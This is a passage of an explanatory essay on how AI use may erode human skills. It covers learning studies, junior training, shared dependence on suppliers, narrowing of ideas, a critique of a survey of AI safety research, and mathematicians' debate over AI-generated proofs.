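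He didn't prove the theorem, but when teachers later introduced these sequences he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed the story, and one gifted child's experience is weak evidence, but it fits the school trial in which pupils who used an ordinary chatbot did well in practice and then worse in the exam.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, claims that nobody can deeply understand anything by passively absorbing knowledge, however good the teacher. People did learn to write better cover letters just by reading an example, but that is much simpler to learn.

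People can sometimes drop a lower skill without losing the higher one, as accountants did. After spreadsheet programs such as VisiCalc arrived, accountants no longer had to add up columns of figures and could spend more time on tax strategy and risk. But most of them had already learned to add, so their experience is weaker evidence about people who never learn.

### Skills worth having for their own sake

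Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, asks whether it would matter if machines could think for us, or grieve for us. He would protect human thinking even if machines did it better, because he believes people need to think well to direct their own lives and flourish. An article in Prospect traces a similar idea to Kant and Mill, for whom acquiring knowledge also meant learning to think for oneself. On this view, someone who has a chatbot write every condolence letter has lost something, even if the letters get better.

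Few people would say the same of paperwork. Appiah knows a neuroscientist who drafts grant proposals with a language model and wouldn't mind getting worse at writing them, because he regards them as a performance that funders demand. Another scientist might enjoy the writing and miss it. No experiment can show which of them is right, and there is no obvious need to settle the question.

A loss of skill is harder to judge when it affects several groups. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s, Greek men there judged the bread by eye and nose, took pride in their craft and burned their arms on the ovens. By the 1990s, workers tapped icons on a screen. The bread was still good, but the workers knew they weren't really bakers, and employers could pay them less. The craftsmen lost something, but the job was now open to a much wider range of men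 and women, including people the old bakery would not have hired.

### Where the freed effort goes

The usual reply to worries about deskilling is that people will put the effort they save to better use. According to the Cosmos Institute's *On the Noble Uses of AI*, a researcher who once spent hours looking for sources can now spend that time thinking about what the sources mean.

This also happened when American pulp mills moved to computer control in the 1980s. Some operators gained time to anticipate problems, and one told the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff that "just thinking" had become part of the job. Another felt like they were riding a powerful horse while someone behind them held the reins.

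Across the economy, new technology may benefit different people from those whose skills it makes obsolete. The economist David Autor (2024) notes that typesetting and fur-trapping once paid well, and that new technology has since created work for oncologists and software engineers. He also points out that most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but not the other way round. Workers whose trade disappears, such as typesetters, can't simply move into a job like oncology.

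So the reply needs evidence about what particular people do with the time they save. The Brazilian students who prepared a talk with ChatGPT saved about two and a half hours and remembered less. They may have gained overall if they spent those hours learning something else, but the study did not record how they used the time.

### Harm that nobody chooses

Some losses fall on a whole profession or society even when everyone in it makes a sensible choice. Matt Beane, who studies work and technology, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI often makes senior engineers faster and better, while junior ones lose the benefit of working with experts. If seniors give their simpler tasks to an AI, juniors may never get the practice the seniors once had.

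Suppose (with invented figures) that it costs a firm £40,000 more to have a junior do some work than to use an AI. The experience makes the junior worth £100,000 more to whichever firm employs them later. If the firm has a 30 percent chance of keeping the junior, it can expect to gain only £30,000, so it uses the AI. When every firm does this, the industry gives up £60,000 for each junior it doesn't train. Juniors could accept lower pay in return for training, but many couldn't afford to.

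Beane's remarks and a similar warning in Work Shift about disappearing entry-level jobs include no figures on lost training. At the software company that doubled its output, juniors may have lost some training, because people came to review a smaller share of code changes and review is one way juniors get advice from experienced colleagues. But nobody measured what the juniors there learned. The customer-support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned more from the AI's suggestions than they had from their managers' coaching.

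Dependence on a few suppliers creates another shared risk. Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated AI systems, and each system fails on one day in 100. When one fails, the other hospitals can usually help. If all ten hospitals use the same system, they all lose it on the same day. Each hospital's own risk is still one day in 100, so none has much reason to choose a different system. Neighbouring hospitals are also less likely to have skilled staff to spare if they have relied on the same tool.

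Chalkidis and Søgaard claim that technology corporations are "effectively monopolizing" generative AI, but they give no market shares. Their demonstrations use DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Such models give users some protection if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws a product, as long as someone has the equipment and knowledge to run them.

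AI may also make people's ideas more alike. If ten teams are looking for a treatment and each has an independent 20 percent chance of finding the right idea, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. If an AI raises each team's chance to 30 percent but gives them all the same idea, the chance that anyone finds the treatment falls to 30 percent, even though every team is better off.

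Sarkar says numerous studies have found that groups working with AI produce a smaller range of ideas. His notes also cite contrary evidence from creative writing, and research in which giving the AI different personas made people's ideas more varied. The clearest evidence from real use is that professional Go players' openings became less varied, though their moves also got better. A narrower range of ideas does more harm in research, where nobody knows in advance which unusual idea will turn out to be right.

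### Whether AI safety research neglects the problem

In May 2026, Chalkidis and Søgaard argued that AI safety research overlooks deskilling and addiction. They searched the technical documents for seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health, and none dealt with deskilling.

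The search covered only keywords in titles and abstracts, so it could have missed papers that used other terms. It mainly covered conferences on machine learning and language technology, while much of the research on skill appears in medicine, education and human-computer interaction. Developers have also given the subject some attention. Anthropic and Google have both helped run experiments on learning, and OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026) lists a Head of Cognitive Outcomes Research, although a job title is weak evidence of what a company does.

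Their description of the harm is less convincing than their count. They write that the consultants who used ChatGPT were less able to answer technical questions afterwards, but the trial found no difference. On addiction, they cite a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users in which heavier users were lonelier, but lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. They acknowledge that most studies rely on one-time surveys and that nobody knows how common AI addiction is.

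Chalkidis and Søgaard make a good case that the researchers who build and test models should study these risks more. They haven't shown that the threats are "immense", as they call them. One of their remedies, enforced time limits, would cut off a student who was learning from the AI as well as one who was copying.

### Why products favour immediate help

A user can rate a chatbot's reply as soon as they have read it. If a company compares two versions of its product by ratings and completed tasks, a version that asks the user to think first will often lose, even if its users would do better without it six months later. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University predicts that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". By then the user may have tried several products and be unable to tell which one caused the loss. People who have lost a skill also need the product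 more, so the company may earn more from them even if it never intended the loss.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest rewarding models during training for promoting critical thinking. A reward based on the conversation could encourage better questions, but it can't measure what the user can later do alone. Developers would have to test some of their users without AI to measure that.

Large customers could insist on such tests. Before buying a tutoring system for every pupil, a school can compare the exam marks of pupils who use it with those of pupils who don't. Somebody paying for a chatbot at home has no similar group to compare themselves with.

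### Mathematicians and the value of understanding

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Days later, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede asked in *After Math* (2026) whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it solved chess and Go.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Terence Tao (2026) published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems to develop their students' skills. An AI can now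 supply the solution without anyone going through this process.

More than 7,000 people had signed within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

The declaration's argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Even if a computer has checked every step of a proof, people may need the practice to learn harder mathematics, and they may value understanding for its own sake. Cohn adds that understanding is also useful, because people without it often don't know which question to ask.

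Gowers agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, whether or not they solve it, but he didn't sign. He thinks mathematicians can legitimately have different aims. Some want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, while others solve problems in order to understand. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, writing for Proofs and Prompts, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs, as they have done with human arguments too long for one person to absorb.

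AI's results could also increase understanding if mathematicians manage to explain them. Cohn had tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and her solution opened up new work that he could contribute to. He accepts that AI solutions may also contain important new ideas, but he finds that they are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, and mathematicians get less credit for explaining a result than for discovering it. Professional Go players learned from a program that gave no reasons for its moves, but they had a strong incentive to work out the reasons because they had to play their matches without its help.

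Students may not have that incentive. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, recalls a student who used to be highly motivated but no longer felt like making any effort, because the models could do everything from a prompt. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao also worries that AI is using up good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion", and that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas in case someone else uses AI to pursue them first. Students who see a reason to practise can still use problems that others have already solved.
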